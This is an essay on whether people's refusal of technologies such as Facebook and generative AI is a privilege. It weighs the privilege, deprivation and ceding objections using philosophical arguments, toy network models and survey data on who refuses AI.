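# Is refusing AI a privilege? The objection that abstaining abandons people who could benefit

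## What refusing a technology means, and three objections to it

Technology refusal is a decision not to use, build, fund or supply a technology. The best-known refusers are the Luddites, English clothworkers who sabotaged machines that automated their work in the early nineteenth century. In 1988 the writer Wendell Berry published his reasons for not buying a computer. Today some artists, students, teachers and software companies decline generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. As *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes, engineers also use "refusal" for a chatbot declining a request, but the dispute over privilege concerns only people's decisions.

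In *Evaluating Refusal* (2024), Abramovich and Ma trace the scholarly idea of refusal to Indigenous and feminist thought, and to anticolonial struggle in particular. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, for example, argued that academic researchers do not deserve access to everything a community knows, least of all its stories of pain and humiliation. On this account, refusal belongs mainly to people with little power over technology, which is almost the opposite of what critics claim when they call it a privilege.

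### Users who refuse and builders who refuse

User refusal means declining to use a technology. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a study at one research university, 13.0% of the students who answered the open-ended questions rejected AI on ethical, environmental or epistemic grounds. They had decided in advance not to use it and kept to that decision regardless of the task, the course policy or time pressure, unlike classmates who used AI sparingly and decided assignment by assignment.

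Some of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) took their art off searchable platforms, which amounts to refusing to supply AI with their work as well as refusing to use it. The artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to abstain, but employers and the companies that make their creative software pressured them, and some ended up using generative AI against their wishes.

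Builder refusal means declining to design, supply or work on a technology. Procreate, which makes a popular drawing app for the iPad, is a clear example because it gave a moral reason for declining to add generative AI. It believes the technology is built on data theft and devalues human creativity.

Most cancelled projects are harder to interpret. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) separates non-development, where an organisation decides not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, where it stops building or using one. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of 91 abandonments drawn from a public database of AI incidents. In a survey of practitioners, they came up in only 3 of 17 cases; bad data, weak performance, money and shifting priorities mattered far more. Neither number is a good estimate of how common refusal is, because the database collects scandals, mostly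 about systems already in use, and the survey had only 28 usable responses. (In five of the survey's 17 cases, the organisation had carried on against the respondent's judgement.) Still, the contrast makes a cancelled project weak evidence that anyone acted on principle.

Withdrawals can also be partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but then continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept the algorithm.

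### Refusal and exclusion

Non-use is wider than refusal. It covers everyone who does not use a technology, whether for lack of access, skill, money or interest, or on principle. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology and society, sorted non-users in a 2003 book chapter by asking whether they had used the technology before, and whether choice or constraint kept them away from it. Page, Wisniewski and colleagues, in *Social media's have-nots* (2018), set out the four groups that result:

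| | By choice | Under constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | The excluded |
| Used it before | Rejecters | The expelled |

A cheaper connection or a training course may help the excluded and the expelled, but it won't help a rejecter who found the internet dull or a resister who objects to it.

From outside, all four groups look like non-users, which is one reason people confuse refusal with exclusion. In the Italian survey behind *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 40.5% of the people who did not use chatbots did not know of them or could not operate them. The other 59.5% stayed away by preference or because they saw no use for them, so even this group includes both people who object and people who are indifferent.

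People who think of a technology as a benefit tend to assume that people without it are missing out. In *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach*, an early paper on people who give up the internet, Wyatt (2000) used herself as an example. She had a driving licence and could afford a car but had never owned one. Others usually took this as a sign of deprivation, and a close friend took it as a failure to grow up.

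Choice and constraint are hard to separate. Wyatt listed cost among the reasons people leave the internet voluntarily and among the reasons they leave it involuntarily, and it seems to belong on both lists. Someone who cancels a subscription after a price rise has made a choice, but a richer person would not have had to make it. Page and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States who called themselves social media non-users, and found some who wanted the social benefits but felt that emotional and social barriers kept them out. *Why study technology non-use?*, by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, describes the opposite case, the user who wants to stop and for some reason does not.

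Confusing people who refuse a technology with people who are excluded from it can distort the whole argument about privilege. A critic of refusal who counts refusers as excluded will conclude that everyone wants the technology, while a defender who makes the opposite mistake will assume that poor people already agree with her.

### The case for refusing

The general case for refusing a technology is older than generative AI and more modest than its reputation suggests. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman addressed researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and design systems for them. Baumer and Silberman complained that the researchers looked everywhere for places to apply technology and seldom considered where to leave it out. They proposed that designers ask three questions about a planned system.

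*Would an approach with little or no technology work equally well?* At a panel on food and sustainability, someone suggested using temperature sensors to map the warm and cool parts of a garden, so that tomatoes could go in the warm spots and greens in the cool ones. Gardeners have made such decisions for centuries, and a neighbour who knows the local soil and weather can give the same advice. Someone has to develop and maintain the sensors, and eventually dispose of them and their toxic parts.

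*Would the system cause more trouble than the situation it addresses?* Another team had designed a handheld device on which churchgoers could take notes during services and find them later. People already took notes and wanted to refer back to them, but participants hesitated because they thought that operating a computer would disturb the "inner stillness" of worship.

*Does the system solve the actual problem, or only a version a computer can handle?* A carbon calculator shows that a hybrid car emits less than an ordinary one. It leaves out the environmental damage from disposing of the hybrid's battery, which nobody can convert into tons of carbon. It also does little to prompt the user to consider cycling or taking the bus.

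Refusing a technology does not require hostility to computers. Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves and told their readers to keep building, but they wanted fewer systems, in places where computing fits especially well.

Researchers studying fairness in machine learning later named the habit that keeps such questions from coming up. The *solutionism trap* is the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. Teams fall into it because of the order in which they work. For example, a team that wants a fair tool for scoring the risk posed by criminal defendants starts with a model, finds that it omits something important, and expands it to include more of the court system. Each step may be an improvement, but no step requires anyone to ask whether courts should use such a tool at all.

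The omission is most serious when people still dispute what fairness means, because code has to use one definition while the dispute goes on. It is also most serious when the social setting is too complicated to model, because an approximation may make matters worse. A tool that predicts which defendants will miss a court date may, in practice, be picking out those who are poor.

Shah, Stroupe and colleagues argue in *Refusing Educational Technology* (2026) that education as a whole is also optimistic about technology by default, despite technology's poor record in the field. Thomas Edison claimed in 1913 that silent films would soon replace books in schools. A 2012 attempt to help struggling mathematics undergraduates with online courses led to lower pass rates than in the control group.

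Shah and colleagues mainly criticise a position they call "critical optimism", whose holders take a technology's harms seriously but still assume that the right guardrails will make it benefit disadvantaged students. They quote a university syllabus that warns students that using large language models makes them complicit in the theft of labour, then encourages them to use the models to produce better assignments faster. They ask what the critical analysis was for, which is a fair question, since an analysis that could never lead to refusal has little bearing on the decision whether to use the technology.

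They recommend "robust caution with a readiness to refuse" when a technology is unproven, and point to medicine, where new drugs and surgical techniques go through years of vetting first. By refusal they mean blocking a technology's entry in order to protect a place and its people, where one can reasonably expect more harm than good. They do not mean a universal "no", and they describe three forms:

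- **Curricular refusal:** teachers present not using a technology as a legitimate option, and examine with students why companies want it in schools.
- **Bureaucratic refusal:** staff sidestep a mandate from above. One teacher, whose district required training sponsored by a generative AI company, joined other teachers and university researchers to investigate whether the tool helped with any real problem of instruction.
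- **Administrative refusal:** a superintendent holds off a district-wide contract and runs small pilots, or a school board demands independent, peer-reviewed evidence.

Some of this, especially the pilots, looks more like delay than refusal. Delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it still does some harm. While a drug is in trials, patients it would have helped go without it, and a superintendent who waits makes every pupil in the district wait too. Shah and colleagues accept that people can lose their jobs as a result of refusal, and that refusing generative AI altogether will be neither practical nor even desirable for everyone. Critics of refusal start from concessions like these.

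### The three objections

The **privilege objection** concerns who can afford to refuse. Critics raised it against #DeleteFacebook, a campaign to quit the social network, and it turns up in less likely places too. Baumer and colleagues mention a community of musicians who reject digital synthesizers in favour of 1970s analog ones, and who face a charge of elitism from people who cannot afford the vintage equipment. Spelled out, the argument runs:

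1. Refusing a widely used technology has a cost, such as lost contacts, work or services.
2. The cost is low for people with money, secure jobs or good substitutes, and high for people without them.
3. It is unfair to take credit for a sacrifice, or to urge it on others, when it is cheap for oneself and expensive for them.
4. Therefore well-off people who practise or preach refusal act unfairly.

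The **deprivation objection** is that refusing a technology deprives people who would have benefited from it. Writers sympathetic to refusal concede part of this. Abramovich and Ma grant that making room for refusal can create barriers to important uses, and Chappidi and Singh note that abandoning a well-designed system may be undesirable when it offers tangible benefits.

1. Some people have a need that a technology would meet, and few other ways of meeting it.
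2. When builders, institutions or campaigners refuse the technology, these people do not get it, or they get it later.
3. Withholding a useful tool from people with few alternatives harms them.
4. Therefore refusal harms people who have few alternatives.

The second premise does not normally apply to one person's private decision not to use a chatbot. It might apply to a company's decision not to build one or a school district's decision to keep one out of its schools.

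The **ceding objection** applies chiefly to builders, and it turns on *replacement*, meaning that another builder does the work that a refuser declined.

1. If a careful builder refuses, another builder will do the work.
2. The replacement will be less careful.
3. Less careful builders make more harmful technology.
4. Therefore, when careful builders refuse, the world gets a more harmful technology than it would have had with them involved.

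The first premise has some support among people who favour refusal. Shah and colleagues observe that both optimists and pessimists regard the spread of generative AI through society as virtually impossible to stop, but deny that schools must therefore go along with it.

The objections are logically independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. An engineer might refuse to work on a cheap medical chatbot for a region with few doctors.

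Suppose first that she is poor, and that she loses the only secure job she has had by refusing. Nobody can say she gave up little. But the patients may still go without, or a less careful firm may supply them instead.

If the region had plenty of doctors and nobody there needed the chatbot, her refusal would deprive no one. A sloppier firm might still build it and sell it to people it would harm, and it could still be true that only engineers with savings can afford to follow her example.

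Or suppose that no other firm can do the work. The ceding objection then fails at its first premise. We still don't know whether refusing required much sacrifice from her. If the region is short of doctors after all, the deprivation objection is at its strongest, because the patients will get no chatbot at all.

The ceding and deprivation objections are therefore in tension when critics raise both against the same builder. If someone else is certain to replace her, the patients lose only the difference in quality between her chatbot and the one they get. If no one can replace her, they lose the tool, but she cedes nothing to a worse builder. A critic who makes both objections has to say how likely replacement is.

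## The argument that quitting is an expression of privilege

The privilege objection took shape in arguments about Facebook. People who stayed off the site had a reputation for snobbery years before #DeleteFacebook. For *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption*, the media scholar Laura Portwood-Stacer (2013) analysed about 100 web and print publications from 2006 to early 2012 and interviewed 20 people who had chosen to abstain from Facebook. She found that public abstention tends to come across as a display of superior taste. (Her title plays on "conspicuous consumption", the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for spending that advertises status.)

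Some abstainers encouraged this impression. A Scientific American blog post on the study mentions Billy, who listened to vinyl records and thought of himself as an "old man" for reading a printed newspaper. Another, Bruce, felt, like the men in his family, that social networking was playful and dependent, and therefore unmanly. Portwood-Stacer said in *Facebook refusal*, a news release by Bowe (2013), that many people had ethical or political concerns about Facebook, such as privacy or the exploitation of users, but that press coverage often portrayed quitters as hipsters or elitists. She concluded that refusal is a limited political tactic. Someone who thinks a quitter is a snob is unlikely to see quitting as a criticism of Facebook, let alone as an example to follow.

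Whether quitting looks snobbish is a separate question from whether it is unfair. Portwood-Stacer came closer to the question of fairness in an essay, *How We Talk About Media Refusal, Part 3*. She drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people's tastes follow their social background. People need to be sure of having enough to eat before they can turn down food because they prefer the taste of something else. Bourdieu called this the "asceticism of the privileged". With media, the need is for contact with family, friends and business associates, and people who already have plenty of it are free to reject a platform as ugly or vulgar. Portwood-Stacer offered this as speculation, but critics of quitting would soon make a similar argument much more heatedly.

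### The dispute over #DeleteFacebook

In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had harvested the data of more than 50 million Americans through Facebook without their knowledge. Angry users urged one another to delete their accounts. Within days writers, most of them also critical of Facebook, replied that many people relied on it too much to leave.

*Vows of Digital Poverty*, on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, quotes the journalist April Glaser, who wrote that "Deleting Facebook is a privilege". She argued that the company did so many things so well that leaving would be an act of self-harm for lots of people. She thought they deserved a better Facebook, and that users should demand one before leaving.

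In *What #DeleteFacebook tech bros don't get*, Jillian York (2018), who worked for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the people who find it hard to leave Facebook. She had heard "a certain demographic", namely white men, tell everyone else to "just leave". She blamed the difficulty of leaving mainly on the *network effect*, by which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The first person in a group of friends to leave gives up most of that value. People with chronic illnesses, marginalised identities or families spread across the world may also lose their main source of support. York included small businesses that cannot pay for a website, artists looking for an audience, and activists calling a demonstration among those who find it hard to leave.

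Steph Mitesser made a similar case in The Outline, using the example of a student whose college had its own email system but whose classmates posted the latest information on Facebook. Rashad Robinson, the president of the civil rights organisation Color of Change, compared quitters to families who opt out of bad schools while others have to stay. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan wrote that "deactivation is the opposite of activism" and warned that the platform would become less informed and less diverse if the people who cared most about privacy and civil discourse left.

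These critics objected to different things. York and Mitesser mostly objected to *telling other people* to quit. York said she did not oppose deleting Facebook as such, but she asked anyone who wanted two billion people to leave to think first about where those people would go. A quitter can satisfy York by preaching less and helping more. Robinson and Vaidhyanathan objected to quitting itself because they thought it made things worse for those who stayed, and quitting more politely does not address that objection.

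Not everyone who quit claimed that quitting would change anything. In The Nation's *Hey Facebook, I'm Quitting You*, Kai Wright granted that the excesses of capitalism need "systems-wide solutions" and that small personal rebellions are not revolutions. Wright left anyway, arguing that people must at some point withhold consent from what they find abhorrent. That is a reasonable account of personal conscience, but it does not answer Robinson's complaint, which was about the effect on other people.

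### Simpson's defence of quitters

The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson replied to the critics at length in *The Ethics of Quitting Social Media*. He defines quitting as neither posting nor reacting on any social media platform, so moving from Facebook to a rival does not count.

Simpson does not think anyone has a duty to quit. Executives, lawmakers and regulators are the people who can fix the main problems. An ordinary user may contribute to the harm by staying, but she can't tell whether leaving would reduce it. He compares quitting to save democracy with buying organic fruit to prevent the collapse of bee colonies. Most people who quit do so mainly to protect their own time, privacy or happiness, and the ethical question is whether this is wrongly selfish.

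He concedes several points to the critics. He agrees that it is insulting to preach quitting to people who would find it harder than the preacher does, because it implies that they lack moral fibre. He also finds it plausible that disadvantaged people lose more by quitting. People who grew up in affluent homes and went to college tend to have many contacts who can help them find work, and social media partly makes up for not having them. Keeping up with many contacts offline takes leisure time, which is also unequally shared. Finally, he accepts that everyone should help improve the systems through which a society communicates, much as citizens should vote even though they do not run the government.

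Simpson's largest concession is what he calls the *Privilege Principle*: a person with unmerited privilege sometimes ought to act in ways that show she recognises the unfairness and, where possible, try to compensate for it. His example is someone who suggests meeting a physically disabled co-worker at a place that is hard for disabled people to reach. By luck, the co-worker ends up better off for having met there, but Simpson thinks the person who suggested it still did something wrong. If so, a quitter cannot clear herself just by pointing out that nobody happened to suffer.

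But Simpson denies that quitting breaks the principle. Under the principle, people act wrongly if they enjoy their privilege without trying to improve anyone else's lot, and quitting may be a way of improving it. Well-off drivers who buy cars with the latest safety features do it to protect themselves, but they also expand the market for safer cars, which eventually become cheap enough for other people.

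Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who wrote a book urging people to delete their social media accounts, turns the objection around. If you are privileged enough to leave but you stay, he said, you are "failing to use your privilege to defeat a system that traps other people". On this view, the well-off have a greater duty to leave because they can most easily bear the consequences of going first.

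Both replies depend on how quitting affects the people who remain. To explain this effect, Simpson relies on the idea of a *convention*, something people do mainly because other people do it. Someone who quits Facebook can miss a party because the invitation went out there, but only while hosts assume that everyone is on Facebook. If enough people leave, hosts will send invitations some other way. A few conspicuous nonconformists are sometimes enough to break a convention, so each person who quits slightly weakens the pressure on everyone else to stay.

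Some evidence supports this mechanism. *Network effects in service usage*, a study of mobile phone services, found that users of a chat service were more likely to drop it if their contacts did not use it. A few departures could therefore lead to more.

Conventions also explain why Simpson rejects the choice Glaser and Mitesser offer between personal decisions and political reform. Households that pay extra for renewable electricity add to the demand for renewables while climate legislation is pending, and they do not obstruct that legislation.

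Simpson thinks Robinson's comparison with schools fails because families who switch schools and people who quit AI want different kinds of things. A family that moves to a better school district wants a better-than-average education for its children. This is a *positional benefit*, an advantage that exists only relative to people who lack it, so not everyone can have it. A quitter wants to be free of a harmful system, which everyone could be. She makes a sacrifice now to change what other people will have to put up with later.

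Simpson suspects that the critics missed this because they had already concluded that social media was permanent. If it is, quitting will always be too hard for most people, and those who left early have only escaped it themselves. But people who believe the situation can't change are less likely to do things that might change it.

Simpson argues persuasively that quitting is not selfish by nature, but he is less persuasive about its effects while others remain on the network. Someone who buys a safer car takes nothing away from the owner of an old one, but someone who leaves a network deprives everyone still on it of her participation. The school comparison therefore still partly holds. When an engaged family leaves a struggling school, the school loses their help as well as its place in the rankings. Vaidhyanathan worries about the same kind of loss when informed users leave Facebook, and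 that loss occurs whether or not everyone could in principle quit.

Lanier's reversal also fits badly with Simpson's starting point, which is that one person's departure has too slight and uncertain an effect to create a duty to quit. It is hard to see how being rich would create one. Simpson makes a weaker claim than Lanier, saying only that quitting is a legitimate way to push for change.

### What happens to the people who stay

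A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. The numbers are invented and illustrate only how the parts fit together.

A platform has 100 users. Seventy are well-off and have other ways to keep in touch, and each of them gains 0.1 for every other person on the platform. The other 30 depend on it, and each gains 0.2 for every other person. Each user also loses 4 through harms such as lost privacy and wasted time. Anyone off the platform gets 0.

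With everyone on board, a well-off user gets 99 × 0.1 − 4 = 5.9, and a dependent user gets 99 × 0.2 − 4 = 15.8. Now 60 of the well-off users leave together. The 10 who remain have only 39 other people to talk to, which is worth 3.9 to each of them and no longer covers the harm of 4, so they leave too. (Sixty is the smallest number that has this effect. With 59 gone, the remaining well-off users would break even.) The 30 dependent users still do better by staying, but they have only one another:

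| Who is on the platform | Payoff to a well-off user | Payoff to a dependent user |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.9 | 15.8 |
| 40, after 60 well-off users leave | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| 30, after the other 10 follow | 0 (off the platform) | 1.8 |

Simpson is right that departures lead to further departures and that quitters are not gaining an advantage, since each gives up 5.9. But Robinson is right about the people left behind, whose payoff falls from 15.8 to 1.8. A complete collapse of the convention would not help them, because they would then get 0. Partial quitting hurts them unless the leavers help to create an alternative.

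Suppose the leavers join a new network that is just as useful and does no harm, and that each person can use only one network at a time. After 30 well-off people have moved, the other well-off users do better by joining them. After 40 people have moved, the dependent users also do better by joining. Once all 100 have moved, a well-off user gets 9.9 and a dependent user 19.8, more than either had before. The dependent users still lose out during the move, when their payoff dips to about 8, but the loss is temporary and half as many people have to go first.

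Getting even 30 people to move at once is the hard part. *Ello*, an ad-free social network, opened in 2014 and began to grow, but according to *A review of approaches to the value of privacy* (2017), new members soon noticed that their friends had stayed on the big networks. Ello shrank into a specialist site for artists. In WPR's *Should We Flee Social Media Or Fix It?*, Lanier himself called it inconceivable to coordinate everyone moving elsewhere at once, though he doubted it was harder than getting people to stop smoking in public places. In the same interview, Ethan Zuckerman, who then directed the MIT Center for Civic Media, called leaving "only a partial protest" and said it was better to start building something else. Zuckerman has type 1 diabetes and followed Facebook groups for people with the disease, so he had some experience with the kind of support York had in mind.

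Real networks differ from the model in ways that affect the argument. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) asked American users how much money they would accept to deactivate a platform for a month. Some respondents could receive the payment, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The averages ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Direct connections accounted for 8.1% of the value on X and 23.7%, or about $24 a month, on Facebook.

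In the model, every user is worth the same to every other user and nothing else has any value. On the real Facebook, people valued family far more than contacts they had never met in person, so it matters a great deal who quits. A housebound user loses almost nothing when a stranger quits, but she might lose a lot when her sister does.

Aral and colleagues also found that people valued a connection more if they had the same person on another platform. A well-off user who wants to leave Facebook can therefore start by adding her dependent friends on another platform, which spares them the choice they face in the model.

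The model's other doubtful assumption is that people who are off the platform always get 0. In practice they may suffer because everyone else is on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students, with money at stake, in which many active users of TikTok and Instagram preferred that the platforms not exist. According to a summary of the working paper, users most preferred a world without TikTok and least wanted to be the only one not using it. They wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok while others in their network kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate it.

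This is good evidence for Simpson's argument, because if most users are in this kind of trap, mass quitting helps them even without an alternative. But college students are not the people York worried about. In the summary, 64% of active TikTok users were worse off because the product existed, so about a third were not, and a person who can't leave the house might well be in that third.

The Privilege Principle seems to require a quitter to find out who will miss her, give those people another way to reach her, and not expect them to follow until there is somewhere worth going. *Vows of Digital Poverty* takes a compatible view. The post suggests that quitting could be a vocation like that of medieval monks, who gave up ordinary life partly on behalf of people who could not. It would be costly and not for everyone, and good quitters would practise it with humility. In reply, a reader described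 writing a blog for eleven years with hardly any comments before finding an intellectual community on Facebook, which someone with a newspaper column could have given up more easily.

### Quitting as pressure on the company

Users can also put pressure on a company by withholding something it needs. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, describe the power people have from producing the data that search engines, recommendation systems and similar technologies learn from. In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete their data. In *data poisoning*, they supply misleading data, for example by streaming pop music to an empty room so that a recommendation system suggests pop to people who hate it. In *conscious data contribution*, they give their data to a competitor they would rather support.

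A data strike can be much easier than quitting. Someone who needs Facebook to reach her family can keep sending messages but stop clicking on sponsored posts, and an Amazon customer can keep shopping but stop writing reviews. Dependent users who could not join #DeleteFacebook can therefore still protest. Many people seem open to this kind of protest. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30% of respondents said they had already stopped or changed their use of a technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so.

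Strikes, though, usually make a system worse for the strikers most of all, because it learns less about them. Data also has diminishing returns. After the first few million examples, another million hardly improves a system, so a company with billions of users may not notice when a small group stops contributing. Simpson's few conspicuous nonconformists might therefore break a convention while having little effect on a dataset.

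The same diminishing returns make it effective to help a competitor, because each early contribution improves a new company's product a great deal. Vincent and colleagues report an estimate that about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best performance it could achieve. The competitor would still need money, and customers willing to switch. But the estimate agrees with the lesson of the 100 users, that people have more effect when they leave for an alternative than when they just leave.

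Some people are also better able to protest this way than others. Those best placed to poison data are machine-learning researchers and other technologists, who are already relatively privileged. Vincent and colleagues suggest that they could use this advantage on behalf of people who lack it, which is a milder version of Lanier's idea. They would have to choose their targets carefully, since poisoning a system that improves accessibility or supports medical decisions would hurt the people it serves.

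### Why generative AI is different

Almost everything in the dispute over Facebook depends on its being a network, but many uses of generative AI don't involve one. A blind person who photographs a letter and asks an AI model to read it to her gets the same help whether or not her friends use the model. The phone study found the same contrast among older services. Chat depended on a user's contacts, but people took up or dropped email and early mobile web browsing regardless of what their acquaintances did.

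Lanier's reversal does not apply here. If a sighted person stops using the model, no convention weakens, and the blind user is neither freer to leave nor worse off for staying. The charge that quitters abandon other people fails for the same reason, at least while there are enough paying customers to keep the tool running. The complaint about preaching remains, and so does the much more serious possibility that campaigners persuade a company or a government to withdraw the tool. That possibility belongs to the deprivation objection.

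Other uses of AI bring positional benefits. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and the employer in effect holds a lottery in which an application polished by AI gets two tickets and an unpolished one gets one. Each applicant has a 1 in 100 chance if everyone abstains, and the same chance (2 tickets out of 200) if everyone uses AI, so the extra effort gains them nothing. But if 99 applicants use AI and one abstains, her chance is 1 in 199, about half the chance she would have if she used AI too.

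If 60 of the 100 applicants abstain, each abstainer has a 1 in 140 chance, and each of the 40 who still use AI has a 1 in 70 chance. People who stayed on Facebook lost out when others left, but applicants who keep using AI gain when others abstain. A well-off applicant who refuses AI on principle, and who can perhaps ask a well-connected uncle to read her cover letter instead, improves the chances of a poorer applicant who still uses it. The privilege objection therefore doesn't apply to her own abstention, but it is even stronger against her urging others to abstain, because a poor applicant who takes her advice will cut their own chances roughly in half.

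Simpson's reply to Robinson also changes sides. If anyone in the lottery resembles the family that moves to a better school district, it is the applicant who uses AI to get ahead, since not everyone can be ahead. (An applicant who uses it only to catch up with people who pay for human editors is in a different position, because everyone could be level.)

Quitting does not spread in a lottery like this, either. Using AI adds about half a percentage point to one applicant's chance when all the others use it, and nearly a full point when they all abstain. Each person who refuses therefore makes it more tempting for the others to keep using AI, which is the opposite of what happens with Facebook invitations. AI companies that paused work on their most capable models in the hope that rivals would follow might face a similar problem. The applicants can't solve theirs by setting an example, but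 the employer could solve it by replacing the cover letter with an in-person test.

Some pressure to use generative AI works as Simpson describes. The professional artists who used it against their wishes did so partly because employers had come to expect it, and an expectation is easier to resist when several people in the same studio resist it. But the artists may be competing on speed with colleagues who use the tools, so the first artist to refuse takes a risk that later ones may not. The severity of that risk depends on her savings and reputation, and we would need evidence about actual abstainers to know how many of them can bear it.

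## Who refuses AI, and what refusing costs them

The privilege objection usually comes with two empirical claims, that people who refuse a technology are better off than people who use it and that worse-off people lose more by refusing. Either could be true without the other. For example, if most people who refuse AI are poor and lose a lot by refusing, critics are right about the losses but wrong that refusers are better off.

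Surveys can help with the question of who refuses. The evidence on cost comes mostly from interviews, and it is thinner.

### Are refusers better off?

The most useful survey is the Household Pulse Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs online with a nationally representative sample. One wave asked whether anyone in the household had recently used AI, and whether the respondent had actively opted out of using it. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analysed 7,209 of the responses for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank.

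AI use rose with income, from 39.2% in households earning under $25,000 to 76.3% in those earning $150,000 or more. It also rose with education, from 41.9% of people who had never been to college to 79.7% of people with a graduate degree.

Of the 2,062 non-users who gave a clear answer, 32.4% had actively opted out, and that share did not vary consistently with income or education.

Ford and Ford treat these as separate findings, but it is worth multiplying them together. If roughly a third of non-users refuse at every income, and the poor include far more non-users, then the poor also include more refusers:

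| Group | Share using no AI | Share refusing AI, if 32.4% of non-users refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $25,000 | 61% | 20% |
| Household income $150,000 or more | 24% | 8% |
| No college | 58% | 19% |
| Graduate degree | 20% | 7% |

The right-hand column is a rough estimate. Ford and Ford compared rich and poor non-users after controlling for age, race and other characteristics, so the raw rates may differ somewhat. They also left out non-users who weren't sure whether they had opted out, and if those people are mostly poor, the gap is narrower than it looks. But rich non-users would have to refuse at more than two and a half times the rate of poor ones for refusal to be equally common in the richest and poorest households, and Ford and Ford found nothing close to that.

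A more worrying problem is that the question about use covered the whole household. Someone who refuses AI but lives with a teenager who uses it counts as a user. The figures on refusal may therefore miss more refusers in well-off households, where someone is more likely to use AI.

Even with these doubts, the survey counts against the view that refusing AI is mainly something rich people do. It does not refute the narrower version of the privilege objection, which applies only to well-off refusers. A professor with savings may still be acting unfairly when she urges her cleaner to refuse AI. But critics can't assume that someone who refuses AI can afford to, because refusers are more likely than users to be poor.

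Privilege does show up in some of the other results. Among non-users, people who worked from home were about 10 percentage points more likely to have opted out than those who did not. Ford and Ford suggest that remote workers may feel AI is being forced into their jobs, but people with such jobs may also find it easier to say no. Black and Hispanic non-users were each about 11 points less likely than white non-users to have opted out (the evidence is statistically weaker for Black non-users), and Asian non-users were 35 points less likely. Women were 7.5 points more likely than men to have opted out. So race and type of job seem to matter more than money.

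The survey did not ask why people had opted out. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, which found that 51% never used chatbots. The major reasons these non-users gave included lack of interest (60%), worries about their personal information (54%) and distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). Only 29% gave not knowing how to use them as a major reason. Two thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 40% said it was not at all likely.

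Most of these people do not seem to be waiting for someone to bring them AI. Better information might not persuade them to use it either. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which learning what AI could do changed their beliefs about it but had little effect on whether they started using it.

Pew offered non-users only five reasons, however, and neither cost nor a moral objection was among them. Its figures therefore can't separate someone who thinks AI is built on stolen work from someone who just can't be bothered. The remaining reason was fear that other people would judge them for using chatbots, and only 3% called it a major one. If that is accurate, few Americans avoid AI in order to fit in, so refusal has not yet become the kind of convention that Simpson hoped quitters could start. (People may not like to admit that they follow the crowd.)

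Some refusal is also conditional. In the Italian survey, only 31.9% of the 222 deliberate non-users said they had no interest at all in ever using chatbots. Many wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability, as did the non-users who faced barriers. Some of those who refused the chatbots available in 2025 might accept better ones. Among the non-users who faced barriers, 70.2% asked for support in understanding or using the tools.

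*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* does not report whether the deliberate non-users were richer than the others. Non-users as a whole were less likely than users to place themselves in a higher socioeconomic bracket (19.8% against 29.4%). Poor pensioners who avoid chatbots were also unlikely to fill in the survey, because it relied on volunteers who found it through newspapers, social media and messaging apps. Graduates made up 69% of respondents, compared with about 15% of the country's population.

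It is harder to separate non-users who can't from those who won't than these percentages suggest. In *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement*, Seo and Ammari (2025) studied 22 older Korean immigrants in and around New York. A survey might well record them as lacking digital skills, but many had decided which technologies were worth the trouble. They avoided those that were emotionally draining or in which a mistake in English could have serious consequences, and relied on family and community helpers for the rest. Some stopped watching YouTube during political turmoil and returned later.

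Seo and Ammari interpret this as a way of preserving dignity, and describe it as a kind of refusal. Their interpretation usefully corrects the assumption that old people are simply behind, but it can be taken too far. Someone who gives up on a voice assistant because it can't understand her accent has made a reasonable choice, though she might choose differently if it could understand her. Defenders of refusal don't help her by counting her as an ally.

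### Dislike without refusal

Survey evidence gives another reason to doubt that objecting to AI is a luxury. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a study that asked people in the United States how they felt about AI in general, how much they thought it would benefit them at home or at work, and whether they planned to use it. Nonbinary participants had the most negative attitudes. Transgender participants were also more negative than cisgender ones, as were women than men. Disabled participants, especially those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, were more negative than nondisabled ones.

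The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on a study of 742 people. They included a nationally representative sample, plus extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants, whom the researchers recruited to have enough of them to compare. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice, mentions another study that also found more negative views among trans and nonbinary people.

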